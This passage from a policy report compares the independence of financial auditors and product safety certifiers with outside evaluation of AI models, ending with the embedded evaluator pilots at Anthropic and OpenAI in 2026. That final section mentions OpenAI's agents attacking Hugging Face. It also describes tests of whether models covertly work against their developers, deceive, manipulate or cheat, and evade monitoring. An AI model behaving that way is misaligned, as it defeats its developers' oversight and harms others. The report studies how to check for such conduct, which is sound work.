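| Developer C | $2 million | 10% | No |
| Smaller customers | $8 million | 40% together | No, if none pays over $3 million |

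The firm would have about five years before it had to give up A and B. To keep A at the same fee, it would need to double its total income to $40 million. Adding more frontier clients would hardly help, because a firm whose only work was auditing the six companies in the White House accord for equal fees would get almost 17 percent of its income from each and fail the test for all six.

A large accounting firm would easily meet a strict 15 percent rule, so the rule could push AI audits towards the firms with the least specialised staff. It might not make the audits much more independent, either. Andersen's worldwide income was roughly $9 billion, so Enron supplied less than 1 percent of it. The partners who ran the Enron audit depended on that client far more than the firm did, and a test based on the firm's total fees doesn't measure their dependence. An AI rule could also limit how much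 of a lead auditor's pay comes from one client.

The EU reform was also meant to increase competition, but *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) finds that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and that the market remains concentrated.

### Inspection results

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its main measure is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For the four largest firms together, this rate was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021 and 26 percent in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures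 for the next three years.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors also pick most audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary audits. Even so, the rates were high two decades after Enron. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in more than a quarter of the Big Four audits examined, although the firms knew inspectors would come every year.

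The sudden fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. It calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of about 17 percent, and puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but none of this one. It also approved the four reports on different dates over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's four all carried the same date.

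Audit firms can challenge a draft finding before the board and then ask the SEC to review it, and both steps are secret. The post suggests that the board removed some findings, but presents this as speculation. The earlier rise is also hard to interpret, because a new board that promised stricter enforcement took over in 2022. A deficiency rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, and outsiders see only the published result.

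### An overseer under political pressure

Sarbanes-Oxley let the SEC remove a PCAOB member only for serious failings, such as wilfully abusing the post. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, so the SEC can now dismiss members at will. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of them. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold the board's work into the SEC, but the Senate took the provision out of the bill.

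The SEC also controls the board's budget. For 2026 it approved $362 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4 percent and the board chair's salary by 52 percent, according to CFO Dive. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, says that the levy "functions as a tax" on companies and that SEC supervision is a check on the board's power over audit firms, as King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* reports. His concern is reasonable, because the board can end an auditor's career. But a levy only prevents companies from withholding money from the board, and doesn't protect it from a government that wants to weaken it.

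The board has since adopted a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was preparing to close its office for investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But it still does enforcement work, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

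### Did the audits get better?

Researchers have used restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, as a sign of quality that does not depend on inspectors' opinions. Susan Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* (2014) shows that restatements rose to a peak in 2006 and roughly halved by 2009. The rise probably reflects stricter checking under the new law, which uncovered old mistakes. The later fall is consistent with better accounts, but companies would also restate less if their auditors had become less thorough.

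The evidence for banning consulting is thin. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had restated their accounts with similar ones that had not, using fee data from before the ban. Companies that bought systems design or internal auditing from their auditor were no more likely to restate. Those that bought tax services restated less often, which fits the profession's argument that such work improves an audit. The ban may still help readers trust the audit, which is the purpose of independence in appearance.

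The case for inspections is stronger. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that they were on average worse than those that stayed. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to PCAOB inspection with those whose auditors were in countries that refused to let inspectors in. The companies with inspectable auditors received more going-concern warnings and more reports of weak financial controls, and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so an overseer can apparently improve audits without changing who pays. The countries that refused inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the result agrees with the back-checks in Gujarat.

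Rotating auditors has a mixed record. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that when the partner changed, Chinese auditors demanded more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner presumably expected a colleague to read the files, and the new partner was reading them for the first time.

Changing the whole audit firm costs more. Sarbanes-Oxley required a study of the idea, and in 2003 almost all the large audit firms that the congressional auditor surveyed expected a first-year audit to cost over 20 percent more than a later one. The firms had an interest in saying so, but evidence from Italy also suggests that changing firms has drawbacks. Italy has required firm rotation since the 1970s, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that reported earnings there were less reliable in a new auditor's first three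 years than later on. Nagy (2005), by contrast, studied companies that had to replace Andersen when it collapsed and found that the smaller ones reported earnings more cautiously afterwards. Those companies were under unusual suspicion, however, which may explain the caution.

Partner rotation would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but firm rotation would be awkward. A ten-year limit is longer than ChatGPT has existed, while a limit of two or three years could soon use up the few firms able to do the work.

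### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Journalists at the Financial Times had questioned the company's figures for years.

The EU's rules on conflicts offered little protection. Wirecard's fees were tiny beside EY's income, so the 15 percent test was irrelevant, and the rotation limit had not yet forced EY out. EY's main failure was relying for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to verify much of the cash, when it could have asked the bank directly. An auditor that Wirecard had not hired might have been more suspicious, but EY would probably have exposed the fraud sooner just by following this standard procedure.

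Public bodies did no better. Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the journalists. The head of the country's audit oversight body lost his job after admitting he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. In 2023 the oversight body fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest entities in Germany. By then, parliament had already ended the extensions beyond ten years and made auditors liable for larger sums.

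### What happens when an auditor refuses

A financial auditor cannot close a company or stop it from selling its products. It can give a clean opinion, a qualified opinion that objects to particular points, or an adverse opinion, meaning the accounts as a whole are misleading. If it cannot get enough evidence, it can decline to give an opinion.

An auditor's opinion matters because regulators, stock exchanges and lenders rely on it. American securities law requires listed companies to file audited accounts every year, and the SEC does not accept accounts with an adverse opinion or no opinion. A company without acceptable accounts loses the quickest route to selling new shares, and its stock exchange can eventually delist it. Loan contracts often require audited accounts too. When EY refused to sign Wirecard's accounts for 2019, Wirecard warned that banks could call in about €2 billion of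 loans, and it filed for insolvency a week later.

A healthier company can survive an auditor's refusal. In October 2024 EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI data centres, saying it was unwilling to be associated with the accounts management had prepared. The shares fell by about a third in a day. The company kept selling servers, hired BDO as its new auditor, and filed its overdue accounts the following February, just in time to stay listed on Nasdaq. A committee set up by its board found no evidence of fraud.

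If an American auditor finds a serious illegal act and the directors do not deal with it, the auditor must also report this formally to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board fails to do so, the auditor must tell the SEC itself.

An AI law could likewise make a clean audit a condition of something the developer needs, as Brundage and colleagues propose for government contracts, and require auditors to report grave dangers to a regulator. Neither requirement would give the auditor a veto. A condition on selling shares would pressure a developer that needs investors' money, but it would do little to stop one that already has enough money from releasing a dangerous model next week.

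### How far accounting resembles AI safety

Accountants apply settled criteria that neither they nor their clients write. Sarbanes-Oxley requires that most trustees of the body that sets American accounting rules have had no connection with an audit firm for at least two years, and it also funds that body through a levy. In AI, Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors as "nascent". They want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of checking those the company prefers. That is sensible while the company's measures may be poor, but it gives AI auditors more discretion than accountants have, and so more room for the unconscious bias that Bazerman describes.

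Financial accounts are also easier to check against outside evidence than an AI developer's claims about its model. A bank can confirm a company's cash balance and has no stake in the answer, whereas the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested the model. Some parts of accounts are hard to confirm too, because they contain many estimates, such as the future value of a power plant. But nobody counts corrected AI audits as Scholz counted restatements, so it would be hard to tell whether a new independence rule had improved the audits.

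The closest parallel is with audits of procedure. Auditors of larger American companies also give an opinion on internal controls, such as whether a second person must approve a payment. An AI auditor could similarly check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results. An overseer could then inspect the auditor's files for missing evidence, as the PCAOB does, without having to decide whether the model is safe. But such an audit, like the assessments promised in the White House accord, would not show whether the developer's own policy was strict enough.

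## Safety certifiers that can block a product

Many safety certifiers can stop a company from selling its products, whereas an auditor who refuses to sign the company's accounts cannot. Medical devices in Europe, aircraft and medicines in the United States, and tall buildings in England need a reviewer's approval before the public may use them.

| Regime | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer can stop |
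|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, EU | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Sale |
| Boeing aircraft, US | Boeing picks employees, whom the regulator must approve | Boeing | Approval of a design or of a finished aircraft, under the regulator's authority |
| Tall buildings, England | The law names one public regulator | Developers, through the regulator's charges | Construction and occupation |
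| Medicines, US | The law names one public agency | Drug companies and taxpayers | Sale |

### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, as the notified body for its breast implants. From about 2001 PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. Some 300,000 women received PIP implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

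TÜV Rheinland could have suspended PIP's certificate at any time, but it never noticed the fraud. Its assessors visited the factory eight times in about ten years and announced every visit, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. The assessors did not test any implants or examine PIP's purchasing records. This does not prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, because PIP deceived it and EU law at the time required little more than the firm did.

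Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000 because PIP was insolvent. She argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the wrong silicone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might break the rules. The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but held that national law determines when a careless one must compensate them.

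Germany's highest civil court then dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had alerted TÜV Rheinland to the fraud. In France, a commercial court in Toulon had held the firm liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, but France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021. Liability to patients raises S, the penalty for a false report in the earlier inequality, but it is a weak deterrent when it comes 11 years after the scandal and only in some countries.

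Other certifiers seemed willing to approve products they had good reason to doubt. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same faults as one its maker had already recalled. They offered it to several notified bodies and found one prepared to approve it. A manufacturer that can choose its certifier needs only one willing body to get a faulty product approved.

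The EU replaced its device rules in 2017. The new regulation deals with several of these problems:

- The notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices.
- Assessors who used to work for a manufacturer, or advise it, may not assess it for three years. A lead auditor should normally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
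- The pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the results of their assessments.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier refusal.

A surprise visit that tested the gel would probably have exposed PIP, just as a call to the bank would have exposed Wirecard. The rule on refusals makes it harder for manufacturers to shop for a lenient certifier. These rules are stricter than those for notified bodies under the AI Act, which requires no cooling-off period. But manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers, and TÜV Rheinland is still a certifier. A shortage of notified bodies, covered in a later section, has delayed full adoption of the new rules.

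### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before American airlines can fly it. Taxes fund most of the FAA's work, so it does not depend on Boeing for fees. However, the law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's own employees, and it has done so in some form for decades. Since 2009 Boeing has paid a unit of its own employees to judge, on the FAA's behalf, whether Boeing's work meets the FAA's rules. At the time of the crashes described below, the unit had about 1,500 members, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

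Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a new flight-control program, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes the sensor it was using gave false readings.

In September 2020, the House of Representatives' transport committee reported that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to play down MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and regulators might have required that training if they had seen MCAS as an important new function. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this, but the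 committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Among those who answered, 39 percent said they had faced undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. They were in a worse position than an ordinary company-paid auditor because they could lose their jobs, not just one client.

But the FAA's own staff also failed. FAA managers twice overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, once on the MAX's rudder cables and once on lightning protection for another aircraft. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency could have grounded the aircraft but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months after that estimate. China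 and the EU grounded the MAX before the United States did.

In December 2020, Congress passed a reform act that requires the FAA to approve each new member of the Boeing unit and assign its own advisers to them. The act also lets the FAA fine managers who interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

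These rules reduced the conflict but did not end it. An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against its members through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a MAX in flight because Boeing had left out four bolts. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and other violations. It alleged that a member of the unit had found that an aircraft did not meet the standards, and that a Boeing employee had then pressed the member to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

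Even so, the FAA has continued to delegate, largely for practical reasons. In 2019 its acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American aviation had also been very safe under the same system for years before the MAX. The FAA renewed the unit's authority for three years from June 2025. It had taken over issuing the final certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but at the end of September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, in alternate weeks.

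An AI regulator with a few dozen specialists would face a similar temptation to let the developer's own staff do most of the checking. The FAA's experience suggests that the regulator should at least assess new or altered safety features itself. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

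### Tall buildings in England

Grenfell Tower, a block of flats owned by the London borough of Kensington and Chelsea, caught fire in June 2017, and 72 people died. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in combustible cladding. The council's own building control department, whose job was to check the work against safety regulations, had certified the refurbishment as complete.

Since 1984 most English developers have been able to choose between the council's inspectors and a private firm. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition gave councils a similar one. It also found that the National House Building Council, a large private inspector, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders used combustible insulation on tall buildings. The Building Control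 Independent Panel (2026), which the government created to follow up the inquiry, reports that only councils can issue a formal notice to stop work, so a private inspector who wants one must hand the project back to the council and lose the client. The panel heard that some inspectors delay this step to protect commercial relationships.

Grenfell suggests that private fees are not the only problem, because a public body did the checking there. The panel sees a separate conflict of interest when councils enforce building rules on their own large projects. A regulator can be less independent when it belongs to the same organisation as the project it reviews, even if no money changes hands.

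Under the Building Safety Act 2022, developers can no longer choose the inspector for higher-risk buildings, mainly new residential blocks of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Since October 2023 they have had to apply to the Building Safety Regulator, a public body that charges for its work but does not advise them as clients. Starting work before the regulator approves the plans is an offence, whereas under the old system builders did not have to wait for approval. A new block then needs a second approval before residents can move in.

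In 2025, the Building Safety Regulator told a House of Lords committee about a newly finished building where the fire brigade had found multiple failures in the fire safety systems. The regulator refused to let residents move in until the developer had repaired them. By the end of August 2025, it had also refused 268 of the 346 applications it had assessed for certificates showing that the owners of occupied buildings were managing fire and structural risks.

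Some improvement came without a veto. Since 2021, safety officials have advised councils on fire risks when developers seek planning permission for tall buildings, but the councils make the final decision. The officials objected to 57 percent of applications in 2022 and 17 percent in 2024, as developers responded to their advice and to new guidance that tall blocks should have two staircases.

The veto also caused long delays. The law gives the regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks for work on an existing one. In August 2025 the median wait for approval of a new building was 43 weeks, according to Housing Today (2026). *Building Safety Regulator* (Dixon, 2025), a minister's answer to Parliament, reports that 930 decisions in the year to October 2025 took more than 12 weeks.

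Many applicants were waiting for approval to make existing buildings safer. The Lords committee found that delays were holding up the removal of dangerous cladding, according to *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025). *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (Parry, 2025) describes residents trapped in unsafe homes they could not sell. Parliament had designed the approval to keep dangerous work from starting, but it also delayed repairs.

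The regulator had planned to borrow inspectors, fire specialists and engineers from councils, fire services and private firms. Assembling a team took five or six weeks on average, more than half the time it had to review work on an existing building. When two private inspection companies failed, the regulator had to take over 50 partly built or nearly finished blocks, some with years of records missing. Developers contributed to the delays too. The regulator rejected 40 percent of applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires.

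In August 2025 the Building Safety Regulator set up an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors and engineers. It also began approving some plans with conditions, so that building could start while the developer finished less critical parts of the design. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives results for the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026.

| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time | Approved |
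|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 95% |
| Remediation, such as replacing cladding | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 91% |

Applications for new buildings now take less than half as long as in August 2025, but a typical remediation application still takes four times the legal limit. Old cases account for part of this delay, since remediation applications made in 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks.

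The approval rate for new buildings has also risen, from 39 percent in August 2025. Better applications or laxer review could explain the rise, and the figures don't show which. They also leave out applications that never reach a decision. From May to the start of August 2026, the regulator approved 82 percent of the 340 applications it decided, but another 300 were invalid or withdrawn, according to the trade association FIS (2026). If those count as failures, about 44 percent succeeded, although many of the applicants will presumably try again.

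It is too early to say whether the new buildings are safer. As of November 2026, no new block had gone through both the regulator's approval of its plans and the final assessment before residents move in.

Developers of most smaller buildings can still choose their inspector. The Building Control Independent Panel concluded in May 2026 that this should eventually end and new regional public bodies should allocate the work according to risk, competence and capacity. Private firms could still do much of it. The panel also wants to consider set fees, because competition may push prices below the cost of a proper inspection, as it did in Gujarat. In the meantime, developers could state a preference, but the public body would decide. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepts the panel's diagnosis and promises further analysis and, where required, consultation.

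### Medicines, industry fees and deadlines

Only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a new medicine for sale in the United States, so companies cannot go to a private certifier instead. In the 1980s, companies and patients, especially people with AIDS, complained that the agency took far too long to approve medicines. The agency lacked the money to hire more reviewers.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines, currently ten months for most applications and six for priority ones. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Fees now supply about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on reviewing medicines.

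A single company therefore has little influence over its reviewers, but the industry as a whole has some. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees only on reviews before approval, not on watching for harm afterwards.

The money and deadlines made reviews faster. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 study by Congress's auditors. They also found that 3.5 percent of drugs approved from 1993 to 2000 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.1 percent of those approved in the previous eight years, a difference that could easily be chance.

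Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that once the FDA had deadlines, its approvals bunched in the last two months before them. Drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later being forced off the market by safety problems, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning on their labels. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the true figure for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere between 1.3 and 28. FDA staff found errors in the data and disputed the result. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors and stood by their conclusion.

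In a larger study in 2012, Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay and colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals, serious warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when reviewers settle doubts and decide what doctors should know. Some of the difference probably arises because reviewers take longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would cause more trouble whatever the deadline. But drugs approved after the deadline had also taken a long time, and they did not show the same excess of problems.

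The studies concern deadlines and do not show that industry fees made reviewers favour the companies. Congress could have set the same deadlines and paid the reviewers from taxes. Part of the response was to allow more time. Since 2012 the review period for entirely new drugs has started about two months after the application arrives, once the FDA has checked that it is complete. In 2007 Congress also gave the agency power to order safety studies and label changes after approval, which makes an early mistake easier to correct.

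Slower reviews can also cause deaths. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the act and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. These estimates depend heavily on how much good the new drugs did, but the harm would have to be several times larger than estimated to cancel out the benefit. Such a calculation is much harder for an AI model whose worst possible failure has never happened.

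### Choice, payment and delay

England's building regulator and the FDA charge the companies they review but don't have to compete for their business. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision cannot take its $4.7 million fee to a more lenient agency. Medical device manufacturers and the developers of most English buildings can choose a different reviewer. These regimes suggest that an AI law should first stop AI developers from choosing their reviewers, and that it could still charge them for the reviews.

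Four regimes cannot prove this, because they differ in many other ways and because a certifier's failures are far easier to see than the dangerous products it kept off the market. The FAA is a clear counterexample to the idea that public funding and a veto are enough. It delegated much of the evidence-gathering to Boeing, then hesitated to ground an aircraft it had approved.

That hesitation may partly reflect what accountants call a self-review threat, since an agency that recalls a product admits its own approval was wrong. English officials have noticed the same problem. The panel suggests that the government consider moving decisions about tall buildings to a separate national body, leaving the regulator to oversee the system. The UK government's *Progress report* rejects letting a planned single construction regulator certify building products, because this would create a new conflict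 of interest. An AI law could likewise give one body the power to approve a model and another the power to withdraw it.

A veto also does not give a reviewer the information it needs. TÜV Rheinland could have stopped PIP's sales but did not test the gel, and the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX but did not know how powerful MCAS had become. An AI reviewer that had a veto but saw only the developer's summary of its own tests would be in much the same position.

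Deadlines reduce delay only if someone also pays for enough reviewers. The FDA's deadlines came with fees that let it hire hundreds of extra staff, while England's regulator relied on borrowed specialists and missed its legal deadline by months.

The delays to cladding repairs suggest that safety fixes need a faster process than new products. If a developer finds that its chatbot helps people make weapons, making it wait months for permission to add a filter would leave the public exposed. But a late change can also create a new danger, as it did with MCAS. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews triggered by major changes and serious incidents, in addition to periodic ones. A regulator could let the developer install the filter at once and send a reviewer to test it within days.

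## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 can see much more than outsiders could before, but none of them can stop a release. The FAA had the opposite problem with the 737 MAX, which it had the power to block but knew too little about.

Outside groups had already been testing the companies' models for years. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let some of them try early versions before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is too late. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models work against their developers, wants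 evaluators to have the same access as employees.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team.

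Anthropic chose METR and controls what the team can see, but does not pay it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details, and it decides for itself how to respond to the findings.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty's staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

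Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic therefore agrees with its critics about the main weakness of the company-pays model while using it. A developer could sincerely hold that view and still prefer an evaluator it pays to no evaluator.

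Accenture is also Anthropic's customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That makes it closer to a second party than a third. It also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a report that Claude was unsafe could lose it some of that work as well as annoy Anthropic.

A month after the Accenture deal, Anthropic published criteria under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so it could lose Anthropic's payments without much difficulty. The people at Faculty who run the evaluation may have much more to lose, as Andersen's partners on the Enron audit did.

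Neither company has a standard to follow on what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, as Anthropic acknowledges. Until one exists, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Accenture's evaluation is an audit or a consulting project.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would assess its models and safeguards. Each has its own task and terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of these terms.

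| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its own software for analysing model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
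| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests |

Apollo Research has the longest stated assignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an Apollo team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, the first on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, and the second on tests, internal use and detection.

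OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge, which it calls "meta-transparency". The rule is useful, but someone still has to decide whether a company wants to hide a paragraph because it is confidential or because it is embarrassing, and often both reasons will apply.

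Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere.

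Transluce's pilot is shorter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives it six weeks from early December and sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends them devices and workspace.
- OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
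- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if this meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

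Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but under the last restriction it cannot tell the public if it finds that the model deceives its users. It can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also bring access disputes to the committee. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

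METR has more freedom to choose its tests. Within the agreed training run and access, it sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again.

Goodfire's work resembles internal review more than auditing. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that a developer has recently tried to buy may find it harder to appear independent, even if its refusal suggests it wants to stay independent.

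OpenAI's protocols for the pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which go beyond what the White House accord requires. However, OpenAI still chooses the evaluators and decides most questions about access.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, shortly after Anthropic announced a similar plan. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall well short of that promise. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

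The most concrete criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) came from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the staff's Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has already approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

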